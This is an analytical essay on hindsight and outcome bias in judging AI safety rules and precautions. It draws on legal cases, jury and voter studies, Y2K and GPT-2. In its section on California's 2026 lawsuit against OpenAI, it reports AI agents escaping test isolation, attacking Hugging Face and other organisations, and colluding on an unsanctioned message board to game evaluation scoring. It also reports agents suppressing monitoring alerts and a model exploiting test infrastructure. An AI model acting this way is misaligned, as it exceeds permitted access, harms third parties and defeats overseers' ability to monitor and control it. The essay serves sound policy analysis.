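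People may make such errors because they consider only half of the ratio. After a catastrophe, they naturally think about how likely it was if the rule was useless, and easily forget that it could also have happened under a good rule. Wittlin cites a study by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff in which people didn't look for the second half of the ratio but used it when it was given to them. She also cites experiments by Mark Kelman and colleagues, who found no hindsight bias when people could easily calculate the original odds. An inquiry into an AI catastrophe could therefore help by publishing both probabilities, though this would probably reduce hindsight bias more than outcome bias.

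Baron and Hershey observe that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If legislators lose confidence in a rule when they hear of a catastrophe, then lose more at a hearing called only because of it, they have counted the same evidence twice. The hearing should change their minds again only if they learn something new from it, such as the cause.

Weighing an outcome correctly as evidence can also have bad effects on behaviour. Pelled imagines two drivers recorded at 66 miles an hour in a 65 zone by equally reliable instruments, one by a speed camera and the other after a crash. A court can reasonably conclude that the driver who crashed was probably going faster, because speed makes crashes harder to avoid. But if courts always reason this way, drivers know that after any crash the court will tend to overestimate their speed. In Pelled's model, this makes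 people too cautious when precautions do little to prevent accidents, but corrects a tendency to take too little care when precautions work well. Officials who can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe might likewise adopt wasteful rules to protect themselves, even if the public reasoned soundly when judging them.

Finally, the strength of the evidence depends on which rival estimate is compared with the promised risk. After a catastrophe, a critic could compare the promised 1% risk with a rival estimate of 20% and say the evidence is 20 to 1 against the rule. A sponsor could choose a rival estimate of 1.1% and say the same catastrophe is almost no evidence against it. Both calculations would be correct. To prevent this, both sides would have to date the rival estimate as well as the promised one, to show that neither was chosen after the catastrophe.

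## Whether courts can set a known result aside

The law asks courts to judge safety decisions by what could be known when they were made, but its procedures help them do this much more in challenges to government rules than in accident lawsuits. When a company or a campaign group challenges a rule, judges ask whether officials had good enough reasons on the day they adopted it. In a lawsuit after an accident, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company took enough care, and they already know about the accident.

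### Reviewing a rule on the agency's record

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. It added in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) that judges should normally rely on the record the agency had when it decided. So an agency normally can't defend a badly argued AI rule by pointing to a later catastrophe. The same limit applies to a developer who cites five years without an incident to challenge a well-argued rule.

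In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the US road safety agency's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had repealed it because carmakers planned to meet it mostly with belts that owners could easily detach. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, a gap the justices could see without figures on later deaths. The same test would apply if an agency scrapped an AI rule after five years without a major incident. The agency would have to explain why those years showed that the rule wasn't needed.

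European judges apply a similar standard. In *Jippes* (2001), a Dutch woman who kept a few sheep and goats challenged the European Community's ban on vaccinating them against foot-and-mouth disease. The Community had ended routine vaccination about a decade earlier, and an epidemic had now reached the Netherlands. The Court of Justice upheld the ban. It held that when legislators have to predict a rule's effects, judges may fault the prediction only if it was manifestly wrong given the information available when the rule was adopted. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about mad cow disease, the court said that EU institutions must amend a rule when new information changes the assessment of the risk, which keeps the decision to adopt a rule separate from the decision to retain it.

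American courts don't review statutes this way, so the procedure would cover an agency's AI regulations but not California's SB 53 itself. It also provides little evidence of whether an estimate was right, because in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as most estimates of AI risk do. A judge who reads the news will also know about a catastrophe even if nobody may cite it. Still, a rule's sponsors and opponents both have to argue from a record the agency closed before the result was known, while a company on trial for negligence usually has no such record.

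### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski tested how people handle the negligence task. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge that boats didn't need in winter. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge if a flood threatened. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The instructions gave everyone this threshold.

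Six witnesses gave mixed evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years (8% a year), though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years (10–12% a year). At these rates, and with neither event sure to cause a flood, the case was fairly close.

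One group of students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors and watched the same evidence presented as a trial. They learned that the city had not hired an operator. In the first winter, a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. For half of the jurors, the judge also warned that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

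| Group | Wanted an operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jury, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jury, after the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

About a quarter of the committee would have acted differently from the city, but 57% of all the jurors called the city's choice negligent. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The warning's effect is even less certain. The data fit a warning that lowers findings of liability by nearly 30 points about as well as one that raises them by 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning helps.

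The jurors also gave higher estimates of the flood risk, as hindsight bias predicts. But those who favoured the operator gave an average estimate of 16% on the committee and 18% on the juries, and those who didn't gave about 7% on both. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number on the side of 10% that supported it. If so, making jurors write down a probability wouldn't guarantee that they had based their verdict on it.

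Some of the jurors' shift might have been sensible if the judge had allowed it. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the two most popular answers in the study. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely under the higher figure, so it should raise the juror's average estimate from 10% to 12.5%, which is enough to change the verdict. But the city couldn't have had that evidence, so the jurors were supposed to ignore it.

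Kamin and Rachlinski list other limits. They didn't tell the jurors that the bakery had to prove its case, each juror decided alone, and people may be more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a committee meeting. They also acknowledge that the committee might have been the biased group, if people underestimate dangers they haven't yet seen. The jurors' estimates would then be more accurate, but it would still be unfair to hold the city to them.

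### Do professional judges do better?

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described an old case to 167 federal magistrate judges, told each judge one of three supposed appeals court rulings, and asked which of the three had been most likely. About four in five of the judges told that the appeals court had affirmed the decision chose that ruling, compared with well under half of the others. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) also found hindsight bias in German judges assessing negligence.

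Judges were much better at setting a known result aside when they ruled on police searches. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, asked roughly 900 American judges whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. The judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the search had turned up evidence. One plausible reason is that search law has many detailed precedents about which facts are sufficient, so a judge can compare the case with those instead of guessing a probability. Negligence law relies mostly on a general standard of reasonableness. If this explanation is right, courts will judge AI developers more fairly once there are specific rules about, say, how to isolate a model during testing.

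Hindsight bias is moderate on average across people and questions. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39, so a typical person who knows the result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), found a small average effect. Rachlinski has estimated that hindsight increases perceived probability by 15%. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 9% estimate for the drawbridge to just over 10%, which would change the verdict. A 2% estimate would rise only to 2.3%, and the city would still win easily. Hindsight should therefore matter most in close cases.

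### From experiments to verdicts

In *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, Peters (1999) warns lawmakers against using these experiments to rewrite the law. Real jurors have more at stake than student subjects, hear far more evidence, and have to defend their views to one another. Peters doesn't think any one of these differences would remove the bias, but together they could weaken it a lot.

He also thinks it's a mistake to correct one bias in isolation. Many injured people never get to court, jurors often distrust plaintiffs' motives, and other mental shortcuts favour defendants. If these roughly cancel out hindsight bias, which helps plaintiffs, then removing hindsight bias alone would make verdicts less accurate.

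Data from actual claims partly support his caution. Taragin and colleagues (1992) studied more than 8,000 malpractice claims against doctors in New Jersey. Patients received money in 91% of the cases where the insurer's reviewers thought the care was indefensible and in only 21% where they thought it defensible. A system that simply punished bad results wouldn't produce such a large gap. But the reviewers also knew how the patients had fared, so they may have shared the bias. Peters cites an experiment in which anaesthesiologists judged the same care appropriate much less often when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

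Peters's reassurance is harder to extend to AI. Malpractice courts hear thousands of similar cases, and expert witnesses can say what most doctors do. The first trial over an AI catastrophe would have no comparable cases, enormous damage, and a defendant that had been in the news for months. The defendant could certainly afford good lawyers, but several of the features that Peters hopes will protect defendants would be weaker.

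### Punishing the company that did the sums

The economist Kip Viscusi found a different problem, which affects anyone who must by law write down risks. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of a carmaker whose cars had a deadly defect. Some read that the company had weighed the cost of a safer design against the value of the lives it would save. Mock jurors awarded higher punitive damages against that company than against one that had done no such analysis. The award also tended to be higher when the company had placed a higher value on each life, apparently because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point.

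This happens outside the laboratory too. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a car fire. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

Jurors may have reacted less to the arithmetic than to the company's decision to go ahead while expecting deaths. That concern is reasonable, since knowingly accepting a risk to strangers can be worse than overlooking it. But to apply the Hand formula, a company has to weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. If jurors punish companies for doing this on paper, companies have a reason to do it in conversation or not at all, and then nobody can check afterwards what they knew.

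If an AI developer wrote "we estimate a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a further precaution isn't worth $15 million", a future plaintiff could quote it in closing argument. The obvious response is to have lawyers remove the numbers from risk assessments. Requiring every developer to produce the same kinds of estimates would help somewhat, because having a number would no longer make one company look more callous than the others, but it wouldn't stop jurors from disliking the number.

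Officials are safer from lawsuits, since American law largely shields federal agencies' policy decisions from claims for damages. They still have to face voters, and if mass deaths occurred, a published estimate showing that officials had accepted some risk of them would be very awkward. Viscusi's experiment didn't test how people treat public bodies, and people may be more forgiving of an agency that doesn't profit from the risk.

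### Remedies

Telling people to try harder, or warning them about the bias, has mostly failed to reduce it. Making them work out how things could have gone differently has worked better. Peters describes an experiment by Lowe and Reckers in which potential jurors rated the work of a company's auditors. The average rating was 4.91 when people didn't know what had happened to the company and 2.97 when they knew it had gone bankrupt. It was 4.21 among people who knew about the bankruptcy but had to consider other possible endings, estimate their chances and supply one of their own. This exercise removed about two-thirds of the bias.

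Kamin and Rachlinski only asked their jurors to imagine other outcomes, which might be why their warning had so little effect. They suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write the alternatives down. Such a form could overcorrect, because in one study people who explained several alternatives gave lower estimates of the result's likelihood than people who had never heard the result.

A defence lawyer may also be able to reduce hindsight bias where a judge doesn't. Stallard and Worthington (1998) found that 29% of people who didn't know the outcome and 57% of those who did judged a decision negligent, almost the same figures as in the drawbridge study. When the defence lawyer told jurors that the plaintiff wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" and appealed to them not to second-guess the defendants, the 57% fell to 37%. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was small and could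 easily have missed a 20-point drop, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Another proposal is to split the trial, so that jurors decide about negligence before they hear about the injuries. In mock trials run this way, defendants won more often, though the plaintiffs who won received more money. Under the usual split, jurors still know that an accident happened, even though they don't hear how bad it was. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports the objection from plaintiffs' lawyers that they would have to describe a disaster while leaving out most of what happened.

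Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed that jurors decide what the defendant should have done before they learn what it did. This works only when either choice could have caused the harm in the lawsuit, which might be true of a few AI cases. For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws could help attackers, while withholding it could leave hospitals unable to fix their systems. Jurors who knew only that a hospital had been attacked couldn't tell whether the developer had released the model.

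Courts could also compare the defendant's conduct with a standard that already existed, instead of asking what was reasonable. Rachlinski favours relying more on industry custom, as courts have traditionally done for doctors. Learned Hand, the judge in the *Anna C* case, made the best-known objection in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The tugs in that case had no working radios to warn them of a storm, and few other tugs had them either. Custom seems a particularly poor guide to AI safety, because it is only a few years old and is set by a handful of competing companies.

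The business judgment rule would go further, because under it courts refuse to second-guess company directors who made an informed decision in good faith. Arkes and Schipani considered a similar standard for doctors but rejected it in favor of split trials. The business judgment rule makes some sense for shareholders, who chose to trust the directors and share in the profits when a gamble pays off. People harmed by an AI system usually haven't chosen to trust its developer and don't share in the profits.

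Safe harbours for compliance look more promising. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme followed a recognised framework. A court can check that without estimating any probabilities, and the breach doesn't change the answer. With a similar defence for AI developers, whoever writes the framework would answer the ex ante question before anyone knows the result. However, developers would lobby for an easy framework, and any framework would soon be out of date. Peters expects companies to welcome such reforms, which he gives as a reason to try more even-handed ones first. A legislature could reduce these problems by making the defence expire every year unless an independent body renewed the framework, and by denying it to any developer that hid evidence that the framework wasn't working.

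### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit over July's attack on Hugging Face could become the first major test of how a court handles hindsight about AI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state is seeking a court order to stop the harm, and wants OpenAI to surrender profits and pay $2,500 for each violation.

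A judge will probably decide the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. The studies of judges are therefore a better guide than the drawbridge experiment or Viscusi's. The legal standard here is broad, so the judge's task is more like assessing negligence than ruling on a police search.

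The complaint mixes things that OpenAI allegedly knew before the attack with things that came out because of it.

| Allegation | When it came to light | What it can fairly help to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Before | That it foresaw this general kind of harm |
| It knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete tasks | Before | That it foresaw trouble in testing |
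| It left out or removed safeguards during experiments | Before | Lack of care |
| It went ahead despite evidence that its security was too weak, and broke its own policies | Before | Lack of care |
| It "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | Before, if anyone noticed | That it could have foreseen this attack |
| It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | After | How good its monitoring was |
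| Its agents also attacked other organisations and OpenAI's own systems | After | Whether its assurances were true, and whether danger continues |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Admitted after; unclear when it knew | Depends on the dates |

The facts in the first half of the table, if the state can prove them, would support its case even if no attack had happened. OpenAI's own publications help prove some of them. In 2024 the company reported that its o1-preview model, faced with a broken task in a cybersecurity test, had exploited a fault in the test's infrastructure to get the answer. Anyone at OpenAI who read that report knew that a model might go beyond the limits of a test. They had less reason to expect hundreds of agents to attack another company for two and a half days, so the case may depend on how specifically OpenAI had to foresee the harm.

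The most important words may be "ignored or missed". If staff saw agents misusing other organisations' computers and let the tests continue, the attack was plainly foreseeable. If the signs were among thousands of harmless oddities in logs nobody had read, calling them signs could itself be hindsight, though the state could argue that a careful company would have read its logs. By late November, Bonta had dropped "missed". The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his newsletter's claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", which implies that someone noticed them.

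The other incidents are also easy to misread. Stanciuc lists attacks on a code repository, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation as earlier cases. In the complaint, the California Attorney General says that OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks since July. Both accounts could be right, because an incident can happen in May and be discovered in September. Such an incident would be evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor in May, but not a warning that OpenAI disregarded.

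The state also relies on newer research. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are relevant to whether OpenAI's testing is dangerous now, but they came too late to show what it should have expected in July.

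How much the later discoveries should count depends on the claim. A court deciding whether to order changes is looking ahead, so it should use everything anyone has learned. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on whether its assurances about strict controls were likely to deceive people when it made them, and California law doesn't generally require proof of intent to deceive. An escape discovered in September is good evidence that the controls were weaker than advertised in May. The judge must set aside what came later only on the claim that OpenAI was careless to run the tests at all, and even then can use it to help establish what OpenAI knew or could have found out.

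OpenAI's reply that every major lab has identified the same challenge is close to an appeal to custom, which *The T.J. Hooper* suggests may not be enough as a legal defence. The reply also weakens OpenAI's position on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab had identified before July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company also says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. California's evidence code bars using later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

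*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluator METR in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. These findings help each side a little, because models that try to game their tests were a familiar problem well before July, but cooperation on that scale was much less familiar.

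Viscusi's problem arises here too. The state uses OpenAI's decade of warnings as evidence against it, and would have had less to quote from a rival that had never published anything about cyberattacks. But a court may also hold secrecy against a company, and the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

The judge could test the claim about missed signs fairly directly. OpenAI could hand over its security alerts from the weeks before the attack and from an uneventful period, with the dates removed. Security specialists who didn't know which were which would mark the alerts that should have stopped the tests. If they picked out the weeks before the attack, the signs were visible without hindsight. The hard part would be finding specialists who hadn't already read about the case in detail.

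## Whether the public credits prevention

Courts rarely judge a precaution that works, because nobody sues over an accident that didn't happen. Voters are left to decide whether officials deserve credit for it. The best evidence on whether voters give that credit comes from natural disasters in the United States, where the federal government spends money both on preventing damage and on helping people afterwards.

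### What American voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more disaster money over the previous three years. They combined election results, federal spending records and disaster damage for more than 3,000 US counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief spending, such as compensation for ruined crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county's results across elections and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

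Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness spending did have a large effect on damage. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next one by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49 million for $6.7 million in extra spending. Each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one cycle, and about $15 in total once Healy and Malhotra added later years at a discount. The estimate is rough. Given the margin of error, the $7.37 could be anywhere between about $1.60 and $13, though even $1.60 is a good return. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably achieve less if the government had already chosen the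 most urgent ones. Over the whole period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

This isn't a clear case of outcome bias, because disaster damage itself had no significant effect on votes. Healy and Malhotra also found that projects started and finished within one presidential term earned no votes, so the problem isn't just that a successor gets the credit. Big projects did no better than small ones. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Almost all preparedness spending is for shared needs, so voters may be rewarding direct payments more than rescue, and an AI safety rule doesn't pay individuals directly.

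Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters value prevention but may not hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents also rated imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as doing the same for relief. In actual general elections between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures purely about disaster preparedness to voters. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them in those elections.

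The two studies are compatible. Survey respondents learned what each governor had spent, and voters can see what a ballot measure would pay for, but someone choosing a president may not know that engineers have strengthened a levee upstream. Politicians may not tell them, either. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Still, respondents didn't have to pay for an imaginary governor's spending, and some of the ballot measures followed a disaster. The survey and the ballots also measured support for prevention in advance, so they don't show whether people still think the money was well spent after ten years without a flood.

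### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation can make a danger look as if it was never real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose engineers reinforce a dam and it holds through a storm. The people living below it can't tell from the dry streets whether the work saved the town or was unnecessary. To find out, they would need to know what the engineers found inside the dam, or what happened to similar dams that nobody reinforced.

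The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, provides some evidence of both kinds. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail and bank account records would disappear. American government and business spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and worldwide estimates run as high as $500 billion. There was hardly any trouble on 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63% said the problem had been mostly hype.

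### What was wrong with the computers

The Y2K bug was real. In The Irish Times' *Y2K*, published ten years later, Peter de Jager, one of the first to publicise the problem, says that organisations paid for repairs because their systems had stopped working when tested with "00" dates.

Some Y2K faults survived the repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards, trouble with emergency phone lines in several places, and a degraded spy satellite system. Most organisations fixed their faults quickly, and none of the faults caused serious disruption. The committee thought the full number would never be known, because companies and countries had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services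 had reported incidents in many of them.

Other fears were greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, projections suggested that 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations) would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A check of systems across Cambridge University's departments and colleges before the deadline found bugs, but none that would have seriously disrupted the university if ignored until January 2000.

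### Countries that did little

The sceptics' best evidence comes from countries that barely prepared. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. According to Quiggin, much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious failures. Quiggin concludes that, except for a few critical systems, most organisations should have waited for things to break and then fixed them.

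The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the effort with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, replies that late starters had an easier job. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut the cost to a few pennies, and countries that started late didn't have to repeat the tests that had shown which equipment was safe. The Senate committee adds that many countries set their computers' clocks back or had extra staff ready to run things by hand.

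The center also argues that spending varied less than it seemed to, after adjusting for how many automated systems each country had. But its adjusted index still runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Quiggin thinks it absurd to suggest that Italy had too few computers to be at risk. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, didn't copy Italy and wait for others to do the difficult work.

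Australia probably could have done that for many of its systems, but not every country could have, because somebody had to write the tools and discover that the chips were mostly safe. So the good results in Italy are strong evidence that blanket checking in 1999 added little, but much weaker evidence that the first repairs were unnecessary. We can also learn little from them about critical systems, because Italy repaired those too. Defenders can infer from the failed tests that repairs prevented real breakdowns, but not that the world needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

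Whether the spending was sound also depends on when someone decided on it. The Senate committee defends the effort by citing what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999, when the estimates for chips were still frightening. One of Quiggin's arguments relies on evidence that arrived later but still before the deadline. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about the bug, expected 35% of failures to come during 1999 and 65% in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin says the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

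That goes a bit too far, because even if the true average had been three critical failures in 1999, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the same average would imply between five and six in 2000. A handful of failures in power grids or hospitals could do serious harm. But the argument was a good reason to scale back, and it didn't depend on knowing the outcome. It could have been sound to start the repairs in 1998 and still unsound to continue them at full scale in late 1999.

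Y2K also shows that prevention isn't always underfunded. Managers who skipped the repairs risked lawsuits and blame if anything broke, but those who overspent could say they had prevented a disaster. The problem had a fixed date and it would have been obvious whom to blame, which is seldom true when voters judge flood defences. AI developers who face lawsuits may therefore overspend on precautions that look good in court, while voters give officials no credit for useful ones.

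### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published only a small version at first, warning that people could use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two researchers at Brown University had already published their own copy.

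Critics accused OpenAI of hyping a harmless model, and later of raising a false alarm. If a company calls a weak model too dangerous to release, people may ignore it when it says the same about a strong one.

There are some good replies to this criticism. Unlike the boy in the fable, who knew that there was no wolf, OpenAI said openly that it was uncertain. The delay lasted only nine months and did fairly little harm, mostly by keeping outsiders from doing research. People later used more capable language models for spam and covert propaganda, so OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of misuse but expected it from too early a model. Still, the delay can't have offered much protection, since two outsiders could undo it within months.

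Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode in 2024. He had become wary of policies built on a confident prediction of a particular future. He worried that governments don't give back powers they have gained ("Policy is a ratchet"), and that people who push unpopular measures, such as licences to develop AI, underestimate the backlash. He was still confident in the original announcement's recommendation that governments track AI's capabilities and effects more systematically. Tracking is useful whether or not a given warning comes true, so a false alarm does less to discredit it.

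A warning may have been reasonable even if the harm never happens. If someone warns of 20 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, we should expect about one to happen, and there is a 36% chance that none will. Whether a warning was reasonable depends on whether it had evidence behind it, explained how the harm would happen, and proposed a response in proportion to the danger.

One Y2K warning fails this test. Many people predicted computer failures on 9 September 1999, because programmers might have used a row of nines as a special code. Quiggin calls this pure speculation about errors that someone might have made, and points out that nobody asked why earlier awkward dates, such as leap years, had passed without trouble. The GPT-2 warning was better because OpenAI had samples of the model's writing, described plausible misuses and took a small, reversible step. The warning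 was reasonable, but its main weakness was that OpenAI gave no odds and didn't estimate how much the model would help a propagandist who could already hire people to write, which makes it hard to grade.

### Scoring the early predictions

The Hugging Face attack renewed interest in whether early writers on AI safety had been right. In the summer of 2026, for example, a participant in the early debates asked Anthropic's Claude models how accurate four documents from before 2015 now looked, and which of their claims were most clearly false. He then told the models to look for mistakes in their own findings.

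| Document | The models' verdict, as he summarised it |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk (drafted 2006) | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
| Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) | Some of the predicted drives have appeared, in AI systems unlike those he expected |
| Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (drafted 2013) | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
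| A 2013 conversation among five people, including Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient |

These verdicts are interesting but weak evidence. The person who ran the exercise had taken part in the 2013 conversation, and he said that he hadn't checked the assessments. Amodei now runs the company that makes Claude. The list contains no documents by people who thought the danger was imaginary, so it can't show who predicted better. "Right about the problem" is also vague enough to fit many possible futures, and the models had information about the attack when they assessed whether the authors had foreseen it.

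Even a perfect accuracy score wouldn't measure the quality of the reasoning. A better test would take specific, dated claims from both worriers and sceptics, remove the names, and grade the arguments separately from the results. A language model trained only on text from before the events could grade the arguments without information about the outcomes.

### When a vivid incident sets the agenda

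The public can also give too much credit to measures that follow a disaster. Healy and Malhotra suggest that American voters may have encouraged excessive attention to airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Meanwhile, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. These figures exclude grants to firefighters that were mostly about terrorism.

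Katrina had a better effect in California. Experts had warned in January 2005 that the Central Valley's weak levees were a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after the pictures from New Orleans. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, which went towards reducing a danger that engineers had already documented.

The proposals American politicians have made since July 2026 can also be checked against how the attack happened. The attack began in a test inside OpenAI, which learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

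- The power to shut down risky models, which House members proposed in July, would have helped only once somebody had noticed the attack, so it would depend on better monitoring.
- September's bill on security standards for AI agents is closer to the cause, provided that the standards apply to a developer's internal tests as well as its products.
- Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, doesn't by itself make a developer's earlier tests any safer.
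- The liability in the draft SAFE AI Act would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to isolate its agents properly.

A bill only loosely connected to the attack on Hugging Face can still be sound. Requiring approval before release could prevent criminals from misusing a dangerous model, which is a separate and possibly bigger problem. But the bill's sponsors would need evidence about that problem, since the attack provides little. Voters who support the bill because it came after the attack may be disappointed when a similar attack happens anyway, and may then turn against a rule that was preventing criminal misuse.

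### What might help

Living through a disaster doesn't seem to make people value preparation more. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had experienced a natural disaster chose much the same split as people who hadn't, whether the researchers measured experience by self-report or by county damage records.

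Information worked somewhat better. One group read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness an average of about $50 million, compared with $44 million among people who hadn't read this. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, but small for such a dramatic claim. An honest statement that an AI rule halves a 2% risk would be much less striking. The experiment also measured opinions straight away, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

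Publicity may help too. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in planning. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the Democrats, who held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the participating counties may have differed in other ways.

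None of these studies tested the situation that matters most for AI rules, in which people learn the odds beforehand, see nothing happen, and then judge the decision. Publishing the odds probably won't be enough to prevent outcome bias, because the students who judged the bypass operation knew the death rate and the result still affected their ratings. Published odds would at least make it harder to claim later that the danger had been certain or imaginary.

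Publishing what prevention work fixed might do more to earn it public credit. After Y2K, the public heard how much everyone had spent but little about what the repairs had fixed. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and made no attempt to compare costs with benefits. An AI regulator could publish the serious faults its auditors found and what each would have allowed a model to do. Auditors would then be tempted to pad the list with trivial faults, so someone independent would have to judge how serious each fault was.

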